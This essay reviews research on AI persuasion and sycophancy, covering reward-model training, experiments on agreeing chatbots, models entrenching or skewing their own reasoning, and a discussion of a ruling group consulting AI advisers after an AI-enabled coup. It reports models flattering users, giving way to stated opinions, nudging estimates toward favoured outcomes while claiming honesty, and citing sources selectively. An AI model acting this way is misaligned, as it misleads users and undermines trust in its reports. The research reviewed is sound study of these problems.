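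Some of these beliefs were closely tied to identity. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in theories about Covid by 11.8. The ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short conversations with AI also reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which can have deep roots in religious and political identity. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 7.3 points even among people who said that most of those close to them shared their theory. Good arguments can evidently change minds on such matters, but participants answered in private, so they could break with their group without facing its disapproval. Most also still believed their theory afterwards, though less confidently.

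The evidence on knowledge is weaker. Better-educated people may be slightly harder to persuade, but the differences are small, and education is only a rough measure of numeracy or cognitive reflection. Some of this resistance may also have been useful. The experiments where AI argued for and against conspiracy theories combined belief changes in both directions, so education may have made people more resistant to false claims as well as to corrections. More open-minded people seem easier to persuade. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief fell by 3.7 points more for each standard deviation of self-reported willingness to revise beliefs. However, the researchers measured this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, and people who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded as a result.

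### An AI that participants did not choose

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI and decided what it would argue. They also paid people to take part, which gave participants a reason to stay in a conversation they might otherwise have left. The results show what happens when people hear a good case against their view, but not how often they would ask for one.

Some results suggest that users might avoid an AI that argues against them. People whose chatbot covertly did so trusted it as much as others trusted theirs, and used it about as much during the experiment. But they were more likely to find it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The political warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also made people less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. These effects were small, but a slight preference for agreement is enough for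 a ruler who can replace his AI adviser to end up with one that never argues.

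## Experiments with AI that agrees with its user

AI systems often agree with their users, so a ruler who wants an AI adviser that agrees with him may not need to replace the one he has. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic system might endorse a false statement, give up a correct answer when the user objects, or assure someone who behaved badly that he did nothing wrong. Experiments since 2025 have found that people often like sycophancy, but the evidence that it entrenches their views is mixed.

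### How training produces sycophancy

Developers usually train language models partly on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the language model learns to agree.

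Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealized version of the training, the probability of each reply changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β represents how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that before training, a model endorses a user's false belief 40% of the time, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 55% of the time. If all endorsements earn the same reward and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by (55/45)^β. With β = 5, the trained model will endorse the false belief about 65% of the time, so a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. But if the model almost never endorsed the belief before training, the same training will still leave endorsements rare.

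However, preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned to predict text and then to imitate example conversations, their scores on three tests of sycophancy were already at least 92% as high as they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

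Commercial chatbots may differ from these small models. Shapira and colleagues cite public reports that lapses in deployed systems came from giving too much weight to users' short-term preferences. But if Yang and colleagues are right, developers can't remove sycophancy just by changing how they use ratings.

### Advice in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

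In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict with another person and read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people whose AI agreed with them rated themselves as more in the right than the others did, by 2.07 points in the imagined conflicts and 1.03 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.34 and 0.49 points respectively. The agreeing AI mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these differences.

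Participants rated the agreeing AI's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the agreeing and non-agreeing AIs as equally objective.

These experiments compared an AI that agreed with its users to one that didn't, but had no group without AI advice. The non-agreeing AI may have made people more willing to apologize, which would explain some of the difference between the groups, so we can't tell how much agreement alone hardened people's views.

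### Political attitudes and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured 3,285 people's political attitudes before and after they talked to AI. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their view, others with one told to question it or one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

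*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04. A disagreeing chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points, and a chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. The changes were small compared with the effect of one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support for a basic income by 21 points.

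The third experiment separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one when the chatbots supplied facts, but there was no detectable difference when they didn't. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a policy works. If it works, 70% of the cities that adopt it will improve, and if it doesn't, 30% will improve anyway. Her adviser tells her about three cities that improved. If she assumes that he picked them at random, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 93%. But an adviser who looks only for successes can find three whether or not the policy works. The facts he gives her are all true, and her only mistake is assuming that he picked the cities at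 random.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument formally and tests it with a puzzle about number sequences. In the test, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related theoretical model in which the AI's approval leads a perfectly rational user to propose a bolder idea, which the AI also approves.

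If the person in the example knew that her adviser mentioned only successes, she would learn almost nothing from his three cities and should stay near 50%. The harm therefore depends on whether users expect the bias and allow for it.

### When agreeable advice brings people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found evidence that users allow for an AI's sycophancy. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

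The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. Yet the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected people to move further apart. The chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

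The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely than the ordinary one to raise an argument supporting the user's view. It brought people's views closer together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not leave them detectably further apart than having no AI (p = 0.34). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something from the AI's information and correct for the usual amount of flattery, but not for any extra.

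These results are reassuring about ordinary decisions, but most participants had probably formed their leanings only minutes earlier and had little reason to defend them. Rathje and colleagues studied issues on which many Americans have strong views, so their experiments are more relevant to a committed political group. Even on these issues, only a chatbot told to agree with people made them more extreme.

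Longer use did not clearly make people more certain of their views either. In a study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) had participants discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those whose AI agreed with them were more certain of their views than those whose AI challenged them, but no more certain than those with a neutral AI. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with a neutral AI, and nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. Over a longer period, this could give friends and family fewer chances to correct their views.

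### Which AI people choose

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabeled AIs, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the agreeing AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

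Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also preferred chatbots that agreed with them. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

However, people don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). These participants were trying to make a decision, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were discussing personal matters, so people may want more agreement when they want support than when they need an answer.

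### Political discussion before and after ChatGPT

All of these experiments lasted weeks at most and used an AI that researchers had set up. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for effects outside the laboratory. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, and compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after. To allow for seasonal changes, they subtracted the change over the same dates a year earlier:

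effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. By this measure, comments by liberal authors became more liberal by 0.003, and comments by conservative authors became more conservative by about the same amount. Wang and colleagues say this shift is equivalent to moving a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

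The researchers attribute the polarization to sycophancy, because comments that looked AI-assisted tended to shift towards the position of the post they answered. If people mainly replied to their own side, most of these comments would reinforce existing views. But the software for detecting AI text was unreliable, and the researchers classed the 30% of comments with the lowest scores for human authorship as AI-assisted, regardless of how many people were actually using ChatGPT.

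A bigger problem is that the researchers classed commenters as liberal or conservative using comments posted between June and the start of December 2021, which includes the whole "before" period of the comparison year. Some people would have been classed as liberal because their comments happened to sound liberal in those months, and their later comments would have sounded less liberal even if nothing had changed.

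Suppose, with invented numbers, that the liberal group's true average is always −0.007, but chance made it −0.010 in the autumn of 2021. The average then appears to move 0.003 towards the centre that winter. A year later, chance doesn't distort the average in either period, so it stays the same from autumn to winter. The formula gives 0 − 0.003 = −0.003, as if ChatGPT had made liberals more liberal. In the same way, conservatives would appear to have become more conservative. The error would be largest for people who seldom comment, because their averages rest on fewer comments, and Wang and colleagues found most of the polarization among less active commenters.

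This problem could account for some or all of the polarization. Wang and colleagues found no similar shift when they pretended that ChatGPT had launched on earlier dates, but those tests might not reveal the problem. The tests also could not rule out the effect of political events after the launch, such as the fight over electing a Speaker of the House in January 2023.

The fall in hostility doesn't depend on how the researchers sorted authors, but ChatGPT may not have caused it. The three months before the launch included the midterm election campaign, and people may have become calmer once it was over. Wang and colleagues also stress that they measured what people posted, not what they believed, so the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT entrenched anyone's views.

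### Sycophancy in current models

Recent models differ greatly, and their ranking depends on the test. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had 11 models judge whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong. The researchers then either stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence or mildly questioned the model's answer without giving a verdict. The table shows how much more often some of the models changed their answer than when simply asked again.

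| Model | User stated the opposite verdict | User only questioned the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

Claude Opus 5 did not give way. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6 in its system card for Sonnet 5, a report on the model's safety and behaviour. Huang and Zhang also found an improvement when the user only questioned the answer, but when the user stated a view, Sonnet 5 gave way far more often than Sonnet 4.6.

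Models were most likely to adopt a user's opinion when their own answers were split. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's answers were most evenly split, a user's contrary opinion increased how often it changed its answer by 91.7 percentage points. A user's opinion may be some evidence on a hard moral question, but not enough to justify adopting it almost every time. People who consult an AI about their values will often ask hard moral questions like these.

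### Agreement that the user asks for

Opus 5's result suggests that developers can remove at least some sycophancy, but greater capability alone doesn't seem to be enough to remove it. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models to adversarial prompts. On a five-point scale of sycophancy, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and the later Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview averaged 1.42, while the generation in between did worse. These scores were already low, leaving little room for improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

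Even if developers solve the problem, they will have removed only the agreement that users didn't ask for. A user can still tell an AI to accept his doctrine, find evidence for it and leave out objections, and a more capable AI will probably do this better. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann, an instruction was enough to make a chatbot more agreeable. Training a model to be accurate may not prevent one-sided answers, since every fact in them can be true. The developer would have to make the AI refuse the request or mention the other side anyway, and a ruling group that controlled the developer could forbid that.

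Asking an AI for agreement can be reasonable, for example when someone wants the best case for her view so that she can compare it with the best case against. But she may forget that she asked for only one side, or colleagues who see the answer may never know.

People who sincerely wanted criticism could still choose an AI that agrees with them. If they judged AIs by how fair they seemed, they might dismiss as biased the ones that challenged them, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did. They would do better to ask each AI the same question twice, claiming opposite views, and compare the answers.

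## Whether language models harden their own first opinion as they reason

An AI adviser that never flatters its user can still be biased towards its own first opinion. Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before answering a hard question. If that reasoning mostly supports the answer the model leaned towards at the start, more reasoning will give the user longer arguments without correcting anything. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a way to detect this bias without knowing the right answers, and found signs of it in all six models they tested.

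### Why a change of mind should be unpredictable

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect her confidence in a claim to rise or fall on average. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. Suppose she is 80% sure of a claim and is about to receive a signal that is right two times out of three. She has a 60% chance of a favourable signal, which would raise her confidence to 89%, and a 40% chance of an unfavourable one, which would lower it to 67%. The unfavourable signal is less likely but would move her further, so her expected confidence is still 80%.

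Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. To test for it, He and colleagues fit a straight line through many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a perfect Bayesian. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise and beliefs that start low tend to fall. For example, suppose a model gives three claims probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then revises them to 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 after reasoning. The changes are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, so the slope is about 0.17.

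### Forecasts, values and paper reviews

He and colleagues used three kinds of question. The first came from forecasting sites and concerned events that happened after the models' training data ended. The second came from a Reddit forum where people post opinions, many of them about values, and invite others to change their minds. For the third, the models decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

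The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They received no special instruction, an instruction to consider that they might be wrong, or an instruction to argue only for their existing belief. The table shows averages across the six models, calculated from the individual scores that He and colleagues report.

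| Method | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no special instruction | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Step by step, told to think critically | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Step by step, told to defend existing belief | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Debate, all instructions combined | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Of the 54 step-by-step scores, 51 were positive. Each score describes a single step of reasoning, so even small scores can add up over several steps. If a score of 0.10 applied at every step and beliefs moved away from 50%, a belief of 60% would rise to 76% after ten steps.

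Telling the models to think critically lowered the score somewhat for forecasts but hardly at all for contested opinions, where the score was already higher. This is discouraging for a group that wants a model's help with its values, because telling the model to doubt itself is the easiest remedy to try.

He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. In forecasting, none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. But debate produced the highest average in the table for paper review. The comparison is also uncertain because a step in a debate may contain much more argument than a step in a chain of reasoning.

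In the paper review task, telling a model to defend its existing belief should raise its score, but three of the six models had negative scores under that instruction, two of them significantly. Either the models responded to the instruction in an unexpected way or the score does not reliably measure entrenchment on this task.

### Whether a higher score means worse answers

For forecasts, He and colleagues could compare the scores with what happened. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

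Combinations of model and instruction with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to make worse forecasts. When models reasoned step by step, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would earn, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a worse Brier score, above 0.25. He and colleagues say this shows that entrenchment harms accuracy. However, an instruction to ignore one side could both worsen forecasts and raise the Martingale Score, without entrenchment causing the worse forecasts. The team found no such link with accuracy in paper review, which they attribute to noisy conference decisions.

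A model can also get a positive score when reasoning improves its answers. Suppose its first answers are too cautious. It gives a 60% chance to events that happen 80% of the time, and a 40% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. After reasoning, its forecasts are correctly 80% and 20%. Its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but its Martingale Score is 2, far higher than any in the study. The score correctly detects a departure from Bayes' rule, but the mistake was in the first answer and the reasoning fixed it. In He and colleagues' data, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so some of what they call entrenchment may have been justified.

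It is also unclear whose beliefs the study measured. The researchers gave each chain of reasoning to GPT-4o and asked it to estimate the probability of the answer at every step "as an independent third-party observer", rather than asking the models how confident they were. The starting belief was GPT-4o's estimate before it had read any of the reasoning. A positive score could therefore mean that GPT-4o was more easily persuaded by arguments it already agreed with, even if the model that wrote them was impartial.

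Three other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78. Two people's ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, though each person judged only about 20 problems. This suggests the ratings aren't peculiar to GPT-4o, but the other judges could share its tendency to find agreeable arguments convincing.

### Newer models and new evidence

Random errors in measuring beliefs don't explain the positive scores. If a judge rates one belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, which looks like a retreat from a strong view and pushes the score down. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, demonstrated this with a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule perfectly. Its score was −0.035 with noisy readings and 0.002 after they corrected for the noise. The correction assumes that errors at different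 steps are independent, which may not hold for He and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o rated a whole chain in one response.

Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected score to five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find the best combination of ingredients in problems such as designing a protein or speeding up a chemical reaction. They chose a batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again. All five overreacted to the results instead of sticking to their first views. This held whether the researchers inferred beliefs from the written reasoning or from the experiments the models chose, and even when the task description hid that the problem was about chemistry.

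These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because He and colleagues' models received no new facts while they reasoned. A model's opinion may harden when it has only its own arguments to consider, yet the model may give too much weight to new data. An adviser like that could be easy to mislead, because if a ruling group's officials chose which figures it saw, overreacting to them would move it towards the group's view.

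Tests of how models respond to contrary information have mixed results. *DERELAB* (2026) reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. GPT-5 mini recognized 95% of the time that a new fact weakened a conclusion, but gave the correct revised answer only 20% of the time. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), by contrast, compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that don't reason before answering, and found no reliable difference in overall bias (p = 0.157). On its questions about confirmation bias, the models tended to lean the opposite way from people, though there were only five such questions.

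Longer reasoning also leaves many first mistakes in place. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then had it solve the same problem with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model reached the same wrong answer in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the test. A much larger Qwen model did little better, at 32% to 59%. The first answer may not have influenced the second, since a model that lacks a relevant fact will probably make the same mistake however it approaches the problem.

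Asking the same model many times doesn't solve this. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and 80% of its wrong answers are identical. That one mistake then makes up 48% of its answers, so asking more times makes the most common answer more likely to be wrong. If other models are also right 40% of the time but only 40% of their wrong answers are identical, their most common mistake gets 24% of the votes, and the correct answer is the most common.

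Shen and Yao tested this idea with a panel of three different models, which they consulted only when the first model's answer had changed during its reasoning. The panel answered without seeing the first model's attempts. Average accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for one small Qwen model and 2.5 for another. A group could consult several AI systems in the same way, but this would help less if the systems had learned the same errors or the group had trained them all on its doctrine.

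### Reasoning towards a preferred answer

None of these studies gave a model a reason to prefer one answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did so by adding a bet to requests for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user said that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. The rule was reversed in half the cases. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should have sent the money to the good cause half the time.

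Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one example, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The estimate in its reasoning started at 54 million and fell to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, alongside repeated statements that it was honest. The reasoning of Gemini and some Qwen models more often included an acknowledgment that they were aiming to help the good cause.

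For most of the models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But the models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was unfavorable, and Betley and colleagues suggest that they may stop early when the first result is favorable. This resembles the selective checking that Kahan and colleagues proposed to explain motivated numeracy. If models stop early for this reason, the length of a model's reasoning is weak evidence of how fairly it has considered a question.

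The same bias can affect which facts an adviser mentions. In another test, a user deciding whether to take a better-paid but duller job asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so a user who checked the citation would not detect the bias.

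Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models and warn against using the tests to rank companies. The giraffe question is artificial, and several of the biases they found were small. Still, the experiments come closer than the Martingale Score to showing motivated reasoning, because the researchers changed only which answer was desirable. The models' conclusions shifted towards outcomes they had apparently learned to favour, whether or not models want anything in the way people do.

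### Models with a political persona

A ruling group could deliberately give its adviser a preference by telling it to reason as a loyal member. Researchers have tried something similar by giving models a persona, a description of a person to imitate. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found that traits such as political affiliation and gender affect how models perform on reasoning tasks. It cites *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning* (Dash and colleagues, 2025).

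Researchers can randomly assign a party to a model's persona, which they can't do with human participants. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), personas with a party and twelve other characteristics gave their views before and after reading a briefing. Changing only the party label changed the size of the revision in their views by 0.38 points for personas with typically Democratic characteristics and 0.13 points for those with typically Republican ones.

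This shows that the label matters, but not why. The word "Republican" may lead a model to imitate group loyalty, or it may simply bring up the factual beliefs that Republicans tend to hold. So identity is still hard to separate from prior belief, even though the researchers control the identity.

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, gave six small open models the persona of a left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. For tweets without persuasion techniques, the average ratings were 3.36 for the left-leaning persona and 3.43 for the right-leaning one. For tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning average was lower, at 2.41, and the right-leaning average was again 3.43.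 News excerpts produced a similar but smaller difference.

The models seem to have portrayed left-leaning users as disliking such language, which is different from judging evidence unfairly. Antelmi and colleagues say that their ratings don't measure a change of belief. In any persona experiment, a model told to imitate a partisan is following its instructions when it gives partisan answers. Those answers show what the model does when told to take a side, but they are poor evidence of how it reasons when asked for the truth.

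### Repeating human experiments with models

Without a persona, models don't reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the materials from four American studies published between 2013 and 2016 on subjects such as energy policy, fracking, immigration and tax cuts. The original studies tried to get people to reason either accurately or in line with their party, for example by telling them they would have to justify their opinion or their party preference. If models reasoned as people do, their average opinions should have risen and fallen across the versions of each study as people's did.

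No model closely matched the human results in any study. The highest rank correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study, and most were much lower. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to qualify for all four comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer so often that it qualified for none. Models that reason before answering were especially likely to decline.

These results don't show that models are impartial. A model without a persona has no party, so telling it that it must justify its party preference gives it no existing preference that could bias its reasoning. Pate and colleagues tried demographic personas with some models in one study and still found no match. The models' support for a policy also followed their own ratings of the arguments for and against it less closely than people's did.

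Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 open models the profiles of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had rated a statement about immigration or fuel, seen how others rated it and had the chance to revise their answer. The models generally revised their answers more than the people had, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the opinions they saw. A government that used such simulations to predict how its supporters would react to unwelcome evidence would probably overestimate how easily they would change their minds.

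## The dispute over a ruler who reflects with AI advisers

Suppose a small group with a shared ideology takes power, and no rival, election or revolt can remove it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle the arrival of very advanced AI, describes one way this could happen in *The value of moral diversity*. People in AI companies or governments could use advanced AI to stage a coup and then keep power permanently. Suppose the group also has obedient AI advisers that know more and reason better than any person. Before it settles how everyone else will live, the group decides to examine its own values.

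Nobody has observed such a group, so predictions about it have to rely on psychology, history and philosophy. Some people expect the group's convictions to harden, while others expect security and good advice to make its members wiser.

### The pessimistic argument

Philosophers call the method by which someone works out what they would value after better information and longer reflection an idealization procedure. The argument for expecting entrenchment runs as follows:

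1. The group chooses its own idealization procedure, including which questions are open, which AI advisers it consults and when it stops.
2. People tend to choose methods and advisers they find congenial, and what they find congenial depends on what they already believe.
3. Within limits chosen in this way, better reasoning mostly produces better defences of the original view.
4. Nobody outside the group has the power to reject its choices or make it start again.
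5. The group will therefore probably become more confident in its original values than its reasons warrant.

The claim about congenial advisers fits ordinary politics. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to advance it, not whether it is mistaken. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects some people to use AI the same way. In an interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he imagines a believer who builds an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". He also recalls a colleague asking whether AI will make people "wiser or more powerfully insane".

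But the preference for agreement may be weak. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, only slightly more than half of participants preferred the agreeing AI. A group that sincerely wanted criticism could also get as much as it liked.

Limits on reflection that suit a ruler also do not always lead to better defences of the ruler's views. A party that refuses to question whether equality matters most can still learn that its farm policy makes people poorer and less equal, and better advisers would help it see this. The argument is strongest for beliefs that the group refuses to question and for those it uses to judge everything else.

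How much a group puts off limits depends on how certain its members are. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are completely certain, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. They resist reflection, and may still endorse their values after an idealization procedure. If their doctrine holds that the leader is always right, as the Nazi politician Rudolf Hess declared of Hitler, it also implies that any adviser who finds the leader wrong is mistaken.

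The same essay describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who lacks this certainty and could therefore change his mind. Real movements include firm believers, opportunists and people who merely go along, and many fanatics eventually reform. We therefore can't tell from a group's shared ideology how its members would treat an unwelcome argument.

### Whether careful reflection leads everyone to the same values

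Forethought argues that it is too optimistic to expect even a dictator to work out what is good through careful reflection, come to want it and bring it about. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* expected this. If careful reflection did lead everyone to the same values, it would matter much less who held power.

They have some good reasons. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognize if someone pointed them out. Very capable AI should be good at resolving both kinds of disagreement. Forethought also expects that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

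However, people could reason without mistakes and still end up far apart. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which help people reach almost any goal. Once technology supplies these in abundance, people will have to decide what they want them for, and may find that they agree less than they thought. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

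In a mathematical version of this comparison, views drift at random, and the expected distance between two of them grows with the square root of time:

expected distance ∝ √time

Reflecting for 100 times as long therefore leaves two people 10 times as far apart. But the model assumes that nothing pulls people towards a particular answer, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments steadily pulled everyone towards the same view, the distance would eventually stop growing.

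Whether such a pull exists may depend on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, Forethought expects careful thinkers to agree more often, but warns that the truth might seem so strange that people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there aren't, people with different intuitions have no obvious reason to arrive at the same detailed values.

Forethought sets a very demanding standard for agreement, though. People must agree closely enough to achieve most of the value that the future could hold. The members of a persecuting party might never agree on what makes a life go best, yet still all conclude that persecution is wrong. Forethought's argument doesn't rule out that large correction.

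A more direct obstacle is that people may not want to follow reflection wherever it leads. In Forethought's example, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money differently, because they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of anyone else. Most people would probably buy the present anyway.

Forethought suspects, without survey data, that most people would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect their views to survive it, or regard their wiser selves as alien. An adviser could explain the wiser self's arguments, but those arguments might be too far from the person's current beliefs. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

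### Choosing how to reflect

If the group does want to know what it would value after better information and longer thought, it still has to choose a method, and that choice can decide the answer. Suppose its members believe that nothing matters more than equality, that equality can't survive unless the state imprisons its critics, and that imprisoning people for their opinions is always wrong. Their advisers point out that these beliefs conflict.

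Whether equality can survive criticism is a factual question, so the advisers can look for evidence. The conflict disappears if it can, but otherwise no further fact will settle whether the group should give up the supremacy of equality or the ban on imprisoning critics. The group might favour prison if its method gives most weight to general principles, or free speech if its method gives most weight to people's reactions to particular cases. Better advisers would apply either method more skilfully.

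Forethought calls such choices "free parameters" and refers readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for a longer version of this argument. People must also decide how much to value simplicity in a moral theory, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. The order in which they consider cases may also matter, as it did when philosophers judged trolley problems.

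If the group picks a method because its members like it now, it leaves their present preferences unexamined. A party that reveres its founding texts, for example, will choose a method that treats them as authoritative. The group could instead try to pick the method it would choose after ideal reflection, but it would need a method to find out which one that was. It also isn't enough for people to approve of the method afterwards, because people who have been successfully indoctrinated are grateful for it too.

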